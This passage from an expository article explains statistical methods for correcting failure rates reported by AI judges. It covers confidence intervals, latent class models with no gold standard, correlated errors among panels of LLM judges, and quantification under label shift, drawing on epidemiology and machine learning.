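5. The interval is π̃ + d ± z·√V, where V is the 1978 variance with the adjusted values. Replace a lower limit below zero with zero and an upper limit above one with one.

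When failures are rare, the shift is usually negative, which moves the interval down. In the running example, π̃ is 1.75% and the shift is −0.05 percentage points, so the interval is centred at 1.70%. The evaluator would still report the ordinary corrected rate of 2.0%. The table compares the methods for this example and for the judge that flagged 1% of responses and raised no false alarms in 400.

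| Method | 12 false alarms in 400, 4.64% flagged | No false alarms in 400, 1% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates treated as known | 1.5% to 2.5% | 0.9% to 1.4% |
| 1978 interval, cut off at zero | 0% to 4.1% | 0.9% to 1.4% |
| Lang–Reiczigel | 0% to 3.8% | 0.3% to 1.5% |

The added counts make little difference in the first case and a lot in the second, where the 1978 interval leaves out the uncertainty about specificity. But if the judge in the running example happened to flag only 5 of the 400 acceptable responses, the Lang–Reiczigel interval would still miss the true rate, because it would start at 2.3%.

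Hársfalvi gives a more extreme example from a tuberculosis survey of 11,862 dairy cattle in Uganda, where 6% tested positive. The test had correctly identified 8 of 10 infected animals and 12 of 12 healthy ones, so the corrected rate is 7.5%. The 1978 formula gives an interval from about 5% to 10%, while the Lang–Reiczigel interval runs from 0% to 14.7%. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, because a test with a 6% false-positive rate would give no false positives in 12 healthy animals nearly half the time. Given the validation results, the cattle that tested positive could all have been healthy.

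Lee and colleagues use this interval for AI judges.

### Resampling and test inversion

The bootstrap replaces the variance formula with simulation. In each round, the evaluator draws responses at random, with replacement, from the judged dataset and separately from the validation failures and non-failures. Each round gives new values of p, Se and Sp and a new corrected rate. After several thousand rounds, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the corrected rates form the interval. Edwards and colleagues list this as an alternative to the 1978 formula and stress that both datasets need resampling, since resampling only the judged responses would again treat the error rates as known.

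The bootstrap is convenient when responses are not independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses an AI classifier to decide whether pairs of items from different peer reviews are similar, and corrects the share of similar pairs for the classifier's errors. Pairs from the same paper have much in common, so each of the 10,000 bootstrap rounds resamples 82 whole papers and then draws new values for sensitivity and specificity. An evaluator could likewise resample whole prompts when a dataset contains several responses to each.

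But the bootstrap does not solve the problem of rare false alarms. If the judge flagged none of the 400 acceptable responses, it will flag none in any resample. DiCiccio and colleagues found that, at the Santa Clara values, the percentile bootstrap interval covered the true rate 89.5% of the time, slightly less often than the normal interval. Bootstrap coverage fell as low as 50% when Cai and colleagues gave each simulated participant an individual weight, as the survey had done to match the county's population.

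Both groups recommend test inversion instead. The evaluator takes a candidate true rate, say 0.5%, and asks whether the observed data would be surprising if that rate were correct. The interval contains every candidate for which the data would not be surprising. However, many combinations of sensitivity and specificity are compatible with the same candidate. DiCiccio and colleagues' approximate version uses the best-fitting combination. Cai and colleagues search a grid of plausible combinations and reject a candidate only if the data would be surprising under all of them. Their method guarantees coverage and takes about half a minute on a desktop computer.

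At the Santa Clara values, the approximate intervals covered the true rate 93% to 97% of the time. They were about as long on average as the normal interval, so their coverage improved mostly because of where they were positioned. For the actual survey data, all of them included zero, while the normal interval excluded it.

### A simulation of a million surveys

Flor and colleagues compared six kinds of interval in the simulation mentioned earlier. They drew 1,000 sets of conditions at random, with a true rate from 0% to 100%, sensitivity and specificity from 60% to 100%, 50 to 2,000 people tested, and 50 to 5,000 people in each half of the validation study. For each set they simulated 1,000 surveys, each with its own validation study, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. They discarded 21 of the million surveys because the estimated J was zero or negative.

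The 1978 interval and three exact intervals that treat the error rates as known had coverage well below 95%, and each fell short of 95% in more than three-quarters of the conditions. The Lang–Reiczigel interval and a Bayesian interval, which describes the uncertain error rates with probability distributions, both had coverage close to 95% but were much longer. The Rogan–Gladen point estimate did almost as well as the Bayesian one, except in the 4% of surveys where it fell outside the possible range. Flor and colleagues prefer the Bayesian method but consider the Rogan–Gladen estimate with a Lang–Reiczigel interval an acceptable alternative.

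The poor result for the 1978 interval is puzzling. Apart from the added counts and the small shift, the 1978 and Lang–Reiczigel intervals have the same width, so the 1978 interval should not have been much shorter in samples of this size. Perhaps the simulation used the 1978 variance for known error rates. DiCiccio and colleagues and Cai and colleagues used the full formula and found much milder under-coverage, and only in difficult conditions.

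The simulation also provides little evidence about rare harms. Its true rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so only one or two of the 1,000 sets should combine a true rate below 2% with a specificity above 97%, as in the running example.

Hársfalvi, whose doctoral supervisor was Reiczigel, provides better evidence for such cases. He tested the Lang–Reiczigel interval under 5,625 conditions, with true rates from 0.5% to 50% and specificities up to 100%. Coverage fell below 94% in only 12 of them. He also repeated Flor and colleagues' comparison on the same 1,000 sets of conditions, with 20,000 surveys for each. The Bayesian interval's coverage was below 93% in 7.7% of the sets and as low as 88.4% in one, while the Lang–Reiczigel interval's coverage never fell below 92.6%.

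This safety makes the interval somewhat wider when failures are rare. Hársfalvi's own interval, which inverts a likelihood ratio test, had similar coverage and was about 8% shorter on average for true rates of 2% or less. In the cattle survey, Hársfalvi's interval runs from 0% to 11.6% and the Bayesian interval from 0% to 9.0%. All three intervals start at zero, and only testing a larger number of healthy cattle could raise that lower limit.

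## From 1980: estimating prevalence with no gold standard

The methods so far all need a gold standard, a reference such as an expert's label that counts as the truth. Many diseases have no such reference test. In *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (1980), Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that an epidemiologist can sometimes estimate both the prevalence and the accuracy of several imperfect tests from how often the tests agree. With AI judges, the same method would estimate a failure rate without expert labels. But the basic method requires judges to make their mistakes independently, and studies from 2025 and 2026 find that they don't.

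### What agreement between two judges reveals

Suppose two judges read the same responses, and that they are conditionally independent: given the true label, one judge's verdict says nothing about the other's. The chance that both flag a true failure is then Se₁·Se₂, and the four possible pairs of verdicts have these probabilities:

| | Second judge flags | Second judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| First judge flags | π·Se₁·Se₂ + (1 − π)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂) | π·Se₁(1 − Se₂) + (1 − π)(1 − Sp₁)Sp₂ |
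| First judge passes | π(1 − Se₁)Se₂ + (1 − π)Sp₁(1 − Sp₂) | π(1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) + (1 − π)Sp₁·Sp₂ |

The four probabilities add up to one, so one dataset provides only three free numbers (degrees of freedom) for five unknowns. Hui and Walter solved this by applying both tests to a second population with a different prevalence, which adds three free numbers and only one unknown, for a total of six each. Using a third test in a single population also makes the counts equal, at seven each.

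| Design | Unknowns | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 5 (π, two Se, two Sp) | 3 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 (two π, two Se, two Sp) | 6 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 (π, three Se, three Sp) | 7 |

To see how this works, take the judge from the running example (Se = 0.85, Sp = 0.97) and a weaker one (Se = 0.70, Sp = 0.95). Both read 10,000 responses to ordinary prompts, 2% of them failures, and 10,000 responses to adversarial prompts, 20% of them failures. The evaluator sees only these expected counts:

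| | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 134 | 1,202 |
| Only the first flags | 330 | 738 |
| Only the second flags | 496 | 598 |
| Neither flags | 9,040 | 7,462 |

On the ordinary prompts, the judges flag 4.64% and 6.30% of responses. If their flags were independent, they would jointly flag 0.0464 × 0.0630, or 0.29%, of responses, but they jointly flag 1.34%. The excess is 1.04 percentage points on these prompts and 8.53 points on the adversarial prompts. Under conditional independence, only the true labels can cause this excess, and its expected size is π(1 − π)J₁J₂.

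The evaluator also knows how much each judge's apparent rate rises between the two datasets. The rises are 14.76 and 11.70 points, and they equal J₁ and J₂ multiplied by the difference between the true rates. Dividing the extra agreement in each dataset by the product of the two rises removes J₁ and J₂:

- ordinary prompts: π₁(1 − π₁)/(π₂ − π₁)² = 0.605
- adversarial prompts: π₂(1 − π₂)/(π₂ − π₁)² = 4.938.

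True rates of 2% and 20% solve both equations, which use no labelled responses. The first judge's J is then 0.1476/0.18 = 0.82, and its sensitivity and specificity follow from its apparent rates.

This calculation requires the true rates to differ between the two datasets, since otherwise it divides by zero. It also assumes that each judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both. Adversarial prompts may well produce failures that are harder to recognise, and if the two datasets come from different models, a judge may err differently on each. Using three judges on one dataset avoids this assumption, but the judges' errors must still be conditionally independent.

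### Two solutions that fit equally well

True rates of 98% and 80% solve the same two equations, with a sensitivity of 3% and a specificity of 15% for the first judge. Replacing π with 1 − π, Se with 1 − Sp and Sp with 1 − Se leaves every cell probability unchanged, because it only swaps the names "failure" and "no failure". Statisticians call this the label-switching problem, and more data cannot solve it.

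The usual remedy is to require that J be positive, as Rogan and Gladen did. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which fits a model of this kind to AI judges, instead chooses the version that agrees better with the judges' majority vote. Either rule gives the wrong answer for judges that do worse than chance. Zhang and Martinez (2025) found such judges in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, which tested seven open-weight models on two sets of reasoning questions under three prompts. J was zero or negative in 7 of the 42 combinations, and in each of those 7 the judge had no reference answer to compare with.

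### Dawid and Skene's fallible raters

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general model for errors in patient records. It allows any number of raters and categories, and gives each rater a table of the probabilities of reporting each category, given the true one. With two categories, the rater's sensitivity and specificity determine the whole table. Models like this are called latent class models because the true category is unobserved.

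Dawid and Skene fitted their model with the EM algorithm, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes for AI raters. Starting from rough guesses of the true rate and the error rates, it repeats two steps until the numbers settle:

1. Calculate the probability that each response is a failure, given its verdicts and the current guesses.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractional labels and use them to recalculate the true rate and each rater's error rates.

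The model therefore gives a probability for each response as well as an overall rate. On the ordinary prompts above, that probability is 89% if both judges flag the response, 15% if only the first does, 4% if only the second does, and 0.1% if neither does. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives every response the first judge flags the same probability, 37%.

### Priors in place of missing information

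With two tests and one population, the data cannot determine the five unknowns. *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests* (Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal, 1995) supplies the missing information with prior distributions, which describe what experts believe about each unknown before seeing the data.

Their example was a survey that tested 162 Cambodian refugees in Montreal for *Strongyloides*, a parasitic worm. Stool examinations were positive for 24.7% of the refugees and blood tests for 77.2%. Specialists in tropical medicine expected stool examinations to miss most infections, with a sensitivity of 5% to 45%, but to have a specificity of at least 90%. They expected blood tests to have a sensitivity of 65% to 95% and a specificity anywhere from 35% to 100%. For the prevalence, Joseph and colleagues treated every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely.

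A computer then alternated many times between drawing plausible true infection counts and drawing plausible error rates. This gave an estimated prevalence of 76%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 91%. Stool examinations alone gave an estimate of 74%, with an interval from 41% to 98%. Only a quarter of the refugees tested positive on stool examination, but the estimate was high because the prior allowed for infections the test missed.

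The results depended heavily on the priors. The prior for the specificity of stool examinations carried as much weight as data from 75 uninfected people, while the survey probably included only about 39. The interval for the specificity of the blood test hardly changed, from 31%–96% before the data to 36%–95% after. Testing more refugees would have narrowed the interval for the prevalence only up to a point. Evaluators don't have decades of experience with a new AI judge, so their priors for its error rates would be weaker or more arbitrary unless they had validation data.

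### A blind spot that both judges share

Suppose 200 of 10,000 responses are failures, and 100 of these use slang neither judge understands. Both judges pass those 100, flag the other 100 failures, and make no other mistakes, so they agree on all 10,000 responses. The latent class model estimates a failure rate of 1% and a sensitivity and specificity of 100% for both judges, but the true rate is 2% and both judges miss half the failures.

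Adding a second dataset doesn't help if the slang is just as common among its failures, and neither does adding a third judge that misses the same failures. Testing how well the model fits the data doesn't help either, because perfect judges and a failure rate of 1% would produce the same verdicts. In effect, the model estimates the prevalence of whatever makes the judges agree. Shared false alarms raise the estimated failure rate. If several judges all flag the same harmless refusals to discuss weapons, the model will count those refusals as failures.

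Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove a general version of this in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. If judges' errors may depend on each other in any way, the verdicts are compatible with every true rate from 0% to 100%, however many judges there are. The range stays this wide even if we also assume that failures receive at least as many flags as other responses.

### What medical simulations found

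In practice, tests usually share some errors. For example, several tests may all miss mild infections. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when a model ignores this. Each of its several scenarios had 1,000 simulated datasets of 500 people, half of them infected, who each took five tests. Four were similar blood tests, and the fifth was a laboratory culture whose errors were independent of theirs. Typical sensitivity was 65% for every test, and typical specificity was 90% for the blood tests and 99% for the culture.

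When the blood tests tended to miss the same infected people, the 95% intervals from the model that assumed independence contained the culture's true specificity only 8% of the time and the blood tests' true sensitivities 80% of the time. The culture did not share the blood tests' mistakes, so when it found an infection that all four of them missed, the model tended to count its result as a false positive. A careful AI judge could likewise look worse than it is on a panel of weaker judges that tend to miss the same failures.

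Keddie and colleagues also fitted a model with a random effect, an unobserved characteristic of each person that makes all four blood tests more or less likely to detect an infection. Its coverage in the same scenario was 95% or higher. They recommend allowing for dependence among infected people even when it seems unlikely, because doing so reduced efficiency by no more than 2% when the tests were independent.

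Analysts could instead fit the simple model first and check it against the data. This is of little use with three tests in one population, because the model has seven unknowns and the data provide only seven free numbers, which leaves nothing to test. Four tests provide 15 free numbers for nine unknowns, but the checks still work badly. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated 504 scenarios, with 1,000 datasets each, in which two of the four tests had correlated results among people with the disease. The best-performing check, a plot of the correlations that the model leaves unexplained, detected some kind of misfit in 74% of datasets, and in 59% of those with 500 people. It flagged the correlated pair only 12% of the time, but the two independent tests 65% of the time.

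This happens because the model adjusts its estimates to match the pair of tests that agrees most, which is usually the dependent pair, and then fits the other pair poorly. An analyst who followed the plot would often add a correlation between the wrong tests. The simple model also tended to underestimate the prevalence and overestimate the sensitivity of the dependent tests. Its intervals for those two sensitivities contained the true values about 18% of the time overall, and larger samples reduced this, to 5% with 5,000 people.

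### Panels of AI judges

Chen and colleagues provide data for testing the three-judge model. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 each classified 1,000 responses as toxic or not, and 65% were toxic according to expert-adjudicated labels. All three judges missed the same 14.2% of the toxic responses, compared with about 4.5% if their misses had been independent. All three also flagged the same 4.3% of the non-toxic responses, about 16 times as many as independence implies.

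Solving the three-judge equations with the published verdict counts gives the following results:

| | Against expert labels | Three-judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of toxic responses | 65% | 51% |
| Sensitivity of GPT-4 | 80% | 97% |
| Sensitivity of GPT-4 Turbo | 66% | 87% |
| Sensitivity of Claude-2 | 35% | 43% |

All three judges look more sensitive than they are, and the estimate misses much of the toxicity. GPT-4's uncorrected rate of 56% was more accurate than the estimate from combining all three judges with this model.

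Many evaluators instead ask one judge the same question several times. Zhang and Martinez tested this with 52,500 judgments on 250 answers, ten per answer from each judge under each prompt. The judges mostly repeated their verdicts, so on the set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A latent class model that assumes independence makes this consistency look like accuracy. It underestimated the judge's total error rate, (1 − Se) + (1 − Sp), in all 42 settings, and its 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts never contained the value calculated from human labels.

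Zhang and Martinez propose a model in which each answer has its own probability of acceptance, with one extra parameter for how strongly repeated verdicts correlate. It generally needs at least five verdicts per answer. On the balanced set, it raised the coverage of intervals for the share of correct answers from 62% to 90%, but its intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers were about twelve times as wide as before. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, which is within the range Zhang and Martinez measured, its intervals for the total error rate contained the true value only about 36% of the time, even with ten verdicts per answer.

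Using different models makes errors less alike, but not by as much as one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the truth. He summarised the overlap in their errors as an effective number of judges,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence would imply fewer than one. Even when they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

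Kohli also applied the Dawid–Skene model, which labelled 70.7% of these items correctly, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On another task, the model labelled 89.5% correctly, compared with 88.7% for the vote.

Results from other panels are similar. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product data, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.36. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 judges provided only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes on three language tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small open-weight judges with frontier ones (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) on choosing the better of two responses. The response pairs came from RewardBench, a general benchmark, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

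| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, product data | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight, RewardBench | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier, RewardBench | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier, PKU-SafeRLHF | 3 | 0.60 | 1.4 |

Better judges are not necessarily more independent. The frontier judges were right 91% to 93% of the time on RewardBench, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing judges from different developers does not reliably solve this. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, but Kohli found a difference of only 0.05, and his most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. Combining strong and weak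 judges worked better for Hossain and colleagues, who doubled the effective number of judges on RewardBench from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones.

These correlations measure conditional dependence imperfectly, because judges that all have low sensitivity and high specificity will make most of their errors on failures, so their errors will correlate even if they are conditionally independent. This cannot explain most of Kohli's result, because he found effective numbers of only 1.9 to 2.4 when he looked at each true label separately. An effective number describes how much averaging reduces random error, not how far a latent class estimate will be from the truth.

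The example with ordinary and adversarial prompts gives a rough idea of that bias. If the two judges' false alarms have a correlation of 0.23, close to the average for the open-weight panel, and their misses remain independent, the Hui–Walter estimate for the ordinary prompts rises from 2% to 3.5%. With a correlation of 0.56, it rises to 5.7%, which is further from the truth than the first judge's raw rate of 4.6%. When failures are rare, even a modest overlap in false alarms can add more joint flags than the failures produce.

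Adding a few expert labels may improve the estimate more than adding judges. When Zhang and Martinez gave their model the true labels for 10% of the answers, its average error in the share of correct answers fell from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points among judges with a positive J. However, they chose the labelled answers so that the proportion of correct ones roughly matched the whole dataset. This gave the model much of the information it was supposed to estimate, so randomly chosen labels would help less.

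### When the expert labels are wrong

Expert labels contain errors too. In the toxicity data of Chen and colleagues, three human annotators found only 79% to 86% of the toxic responses and correctly passed 80% to 93% of the others. So far, a "true" failure has meant one that the expert would label as a failure. If the evaluator wants to measure something beyond the expert's label, such as what a careful panel would decide, the expert is another imperfect test.

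Suppose the expert in the running example misses 5% of failures and wrongly labels 1% of acceptable responses as failures, independently of the judge. The expert would then label 288 of the 10,000 responses as failures, 190 correctly and 98 by mistake. The judge flags about 164 of the 288, so its measured sensitivity is 57% instead of 85%, while its measured specificity hardly changes. With these values, the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects the judge's errors but not the expert's, and it returns 2.9%, the rate the expert would have reported after reading all 10,000 responses.

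The result is worse if the validation sample's true failure rate differs from the original dataset's. If half of the sample's responses are failures, the judge correctly flags most of the 5% of failures that the same expert passes, and these count as false alarms. This lowers the judge's measured specificity to 93.1%. Applying the measured error rates to the original dataset gives a failure rate of −3.0%. Measured sensitivity and specificity carry over to a dataset with a different true rate only if the reference labels are nearly perfect.

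Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) derive a correction in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. They count correct answers as positive, but the same method works for failures. Let Se_H and Sp_H be the expert's sensitivity and specificity, A the share of all responses that are failures the judge flags, and B the share that are acceptable responses it flags. Then

- judge flags, expert labels a failure: Se_H·A + (1 − Sp_H)·B
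- judge flags, expert labels acceptable: (1 − Se_H)·A + Sp_H·B.

The evaluator observes both shares, 1.64% and 3.00% in the example, and can solve for A and B. A is 1.70% and B is 2.94%, which match the original 170 correct flags and 294 false alarms. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to the expert's own rate of 2.88% gives the true rate of 2%, so the judge's sensitivity is 1.70/2, or 85%.

This correction requires the evaluator to know the expert's error rates, which usually requires more trustworthy labels, such as those from several experts who discuss each case. It also assumes that the judge and the expert err independently. That is doubtful, because ambiguous responses are hard for both, and a judge trained on human labels may have learned the same mistakes. Shared mistakes make the judge look better than it is. A judge that makes exactly the same errors as the expert will have a measured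 sensitivity and specificity of 100%. Choi and colleagues derive the correction mathematically but do not test it on real labels.

An evaluator without those better labels must either trust the expert completely or treat the expert as one more fallible rater in a latent class model. Keddie and colleagues favour the latent class model, even when it wrongly assumes independence. In their simulations, treating the culture as perfect gave intervals for the blood tests' specificity that never contained the true value. But the culture missed about a third of infections, and using an expert who misses 5% of failures as the reference would bias the estimates much less.

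## From 2005: the same correction in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers use *quantification* to mean estimating how common a class is in a new dataset, and *classification* to mean labeling each item. An analyst who tracks the monthly number of news articles about terrorism needs only the count, and an evaluator who reports the failure rate found by an AI judge needs only the rate. Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, treated quantification as a separate problem and derived a correction for the classifier's errors. His formula is the same as the Rogan–Gladen estimator but has a different name.

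Forman, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, also discussed when to use such a correction. A person who reads 100 items can estimate a share of 40% to within 10 percentage points, but estimating a share of 4% to within one point takes about 1,500 items. Automated counting is worth the effort when someone needs a new count every day or month, or counts for hundreds of classes. Developers who test every new model for many kinds of harm need both repeated counts and counts for many classes.

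### A better classifier can give a worse count

The obvious method, which Forman calls "classify and count", is to run a classifier on every item and report the share it labels positive. For an AI judge, that share is the apparent rate.

Suppose a judge reads 10,000 responses, 200 of which are failures. It misses 100 of the failures and wrongly flags 100 acceptable responses, so it flags 200 responses in all, which matches the true number of failures. The developers then improve the judge so that it misses only 20 failures and still wrongly flags 100 acceptable responses. It now makes 120 errors instead of 200, but it flags 280 responses, 40% more than the true number of failures.

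The original judge was right only because its misses and false alarms happened to cancel at a true rate of 2%. If the true rate doubled to 4%, the judge would report 3.0%. Forman considered setting a classifier's threshold so that misses and false alarms cancel, but rejected the idea because the right threshold depends on the share of positives, which is unknown.

In Forman's experiments on 21 text-classification tasks, adding training data did not make the counts from classify and count converge on the true share of positives either. When 20% of the test items were positive, the method did best with about 30% positives in the training data, so matching the two shares would not have fixed the problem.

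### Adjusted count is the Rogan–Gladen estimator

Forman's correction starts from the classifier's true positive rate (TPR), which is its sensitivity, and its false positive rate (FPR), which is 1 − Sp. The observed count is then

observed = TPR × positives + FPR × (total − positives).

Solving for the number of positives gives the "adjusted count":

positives = (observed − FPR × total) / (TPR − FPR).

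Dividing both sides by the total turns the observed count into the apparent rate p, so the estimated share of positives is

(p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (p − (1 − Sp)) / (Se − (1 − Sp)) = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

| Epidemiology | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| Prevalence | Class prevalence, class prior |
| Apparent prevalence | Classify and count |
| Sensitivity | True positive rate, recall |
| 1 − specificity | False positive rate |
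| Youden's J | TPR − FPR |
| Rogan–Gladen estimator | Adjusted count |

Forman's 2005 paper cites no epidemiology. *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates* later pointed out that others had derived adjusted count before him. In work on AI judges, Lee and colleagues credit the formula to Rogan and Gladen, while Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) credit it to Forman in *AuAu*, a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies in language models.

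Rogan and Gladen had required J to be above zero. Forman observed that the formula works for any J except zero, so it can also correct a classifier that does worse than chance. Reversing all of the classifier's verdicts changes the sign of both the numerator and the denominator, which leaves the estimate the same.

The two fields also estimate the error rates differently. Forman trained his own classifiers, and a classifier looks better than it is on the data used to train it. He therefore used cross-validation, dividing the labelled data into 50 parts, training on 49, testing on the remaining one, and repeating this for each part. An AI judge is usually already trained, so every labelled response can go into the validation sample. But an evaluator who rewrites the judge's prompt until it does well on those responses has in effect trained on them, and needs newly labelled responses to measure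 the error rates.

### Why sensitivity and specificity survive label shift

Quantification researchers usually assume that the new dataset has a different share of positives from the labelled one, but that the positives and the negatives themselves look the same as before. This is label shift, also known as prior probability shift. Esuli, Moreo and colleagues (2024), in *An Overview of LeQua 2024*, define it for an item x with label y. If P describes the labelled data and Q the new data, then

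P(y) ≠ Q(y) and P(x | y) = Q(x | y).

For a judge, x is the response and y is the expert's label. Sensitivity is the judge's chance of flagging a response, averaged over all the responses that are failures:

Se = Σ Pr(judge flags x) · P(x | failure).

Under label shift, sensitivity stays the same because the judge's verdict on a given response doesn't depend on how many other responses are failures, and because the mix of failures doesn't change. By the same argument, specificity stays the same. Predictive values do change, because they also depend on the true failure rate.

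Suppose an evaluator validates the judge from the running example on 10,000 older responses, 20% of them failures. The judge flags 1,700 of the 2,000 failures and 240 of the 8,000 acceptable responses. Failures therefore make up 87.6% of the flagged responses and 3.7% of the passed ones. In the new dataset the true rate is 2%, and the judge flags 464 responses and passes 9,536. Applying the old predictive values gives about 407 failures among the flagged responses and 355 among the passed ones, an estimated failure rate of 7.6%, while applying the old sensitivity and specificity gives 2.0%.

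Predictive values would have worked if the labelled responses had been a random sample of the new dataset. But evaluators can reuse sensitivity and specificity, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

### When the kind of response changes

Label shift is a strong assumption. Suppose the example judge catches 95% of blatant failures and 45% of subtle ones. If 80% of the failures in the validation sample are blatant, its sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.85. The developers then train the model to avoid blatant failures, and in the next version only 20% of failures are blatant. Sensitivity falls to 0.55, even though the judge is the same. With a true failure rate of 2%, the judge now flags 4.04% of responses, and correcting with the old error rates gives an estimate of 1.3%, which makes the new version look safer than it is.

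A change in the mix of acceptable responses can cause a larger error. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of ordinary acceptable responses and 12% of those on sensitive subjects such as medicine or computer security. If one in ten acceptable responses is on a sensitive subject, specificity is 97%. If three in ten are, specificity falls to 95%. For a dataset with 2% failures, a correction that still assumes 97% then gives a failure rate of 4.4%.

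*An Overview of LeQua 2024* distinguishes label shift from covariate shift, in which the mix of items P(x) changes but the probability of each label for a given item, P(y | x), does not. If the expert's label depends only on the response, P(y | x) cannot change, so any difference between two sets of responses is covariate shift by this definition. Label shift is then the special case in which the mix within the failures and the mix within the acceptable responses stay the same. These mixes may stay roughly the same in one model's traffic over two successive months, but this is much less likely when developers have retrained the model or when the prompts come from a different source.

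### The method of Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker

Three years before Forman's paper, Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker had published another method for label shift. They wanted to improve a classifier's labels, and the estimate of the class share was a by-product. The method needs a classifier that gives each item a probability, such as a 30% chance that a response is a failure. It uses the EM algorithm, which Dawid and Skene had used for fallible raters, but takes the classifier's behaviour on each class as known from the training data and estimates only the class share:

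1. Take the failure rate in the training data, π₀, as the first estimate π̂.
2. Adjust the probability for each new response by multiplying its odds of being a failure by [π̂/(1 − π̂)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)].
3. Average the adjusted probabilities. The average is the new estimate π̂.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In the label-shift example, the training rate is 20%, and the classifier gives each flagged response a probability of 87.6% and each passed response 3.7%. In the first round, these probabilities don't change because the estimate still equals the training rate, and the average across all responses, 7.6%, becomes the new estimate. In the second round, this lower estimate reduces the two probabilities to 70% and 1.3%, and the average falls to 4.4%. The next three rounds give 3.3%, 2.8% and 2.5%, and the estimate eventually settles at 2.0%.

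With only two possible verdicts, the method gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, or zero or one if that estimate is out of range. It can improve on that estimate when the probabilities take many values, because it then distinguishes confident verdicts from doubtful ones. But the probabilities must be well calibrated. For example, about 30% of the training items with a probability of 30% must be positive.

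Forman warned against just averaging the classifier's original probabilities, which is the same as stopping after the first round, at 7.6%. Those probabilities are right for the training data, where failures are ten times as common.

### Testing on samples with chosen class shares

Researchers can test a classifier by scoring it on each item, but a quantifier produces only one number per dataset, so testing it properly requires many datasets with different, known class shares. Forman created these by removing positives or negatives from his test data until positives made up 5%, 10% and so on up to 95%. He varied the training data separately.

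Researchers now call this the artificial prevalence protocol. *A Detailed Overview of LeQua@CLEF 2022* (Esuli, Moreo and colleagues, 2022) describes the use of a version of it in LeQua, the first competition devoted to quantification. For the two-class tasks, the organisers chose a random share between 0% and 100%, drew 250 Amazon reviews with that share positive, and repeated this 5,000 times. Entrants received 5,000 labelled reviews for training and had to estimate the share of positive reviews in each sample. The table gives the average error for the task in which entrants received the reviews as numerical vectors.

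| Method | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Assume the share in the training data | 32.3 |
| Average the classifier's probabilities | 11.7 |
| Classify and count | 9.2 |
| Adjusted count | 3.7 |
| Adjusted count with probabilities instead of verdicts | 3.0 |
| Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker | 2.5 |
| Most accurate entry, a neural network | 2.3 |

The organisers ranked entries by relative error, and a carefully calibrated version of the Saerens method came first. The methods in the table up to and including Saerens ranked in the same order on all four of the competition's tasks, two of which had 28 classes.

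In the task that supplied the reviews as text, Esuli and colleagues ran each method with simple word frequencies and with RoBERTa, a neural language model. RoBERTa reduced the error of classify and count from 10.3 to 4.1 points. Adjusted count had an error of 3.4 points with RoBERTa and 3.1 with word frequencies, so correcting the counts from the simpler classifier gave a smaller error than using RoBERTa's counts uncorrected.

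Plain adjusted count did less well in the largest comparison. Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2021), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods*, tested 24 methods on 40 datasets in more than five million runs. For two classes, they varied the positive share from 5% to 90% in the training data and from 0% to 90% in the test data. Classify and count was wrong by about 26 percentage points on average, adjusted count by 14, and the best methods by about 5. Their published errors are twice as large because they add the errors for both classes. The 26-point error is a poor guide to AI judges, because most of the classifiers were trained on data with very different shares of positives, whereas an evaluator does not usually train the judge.

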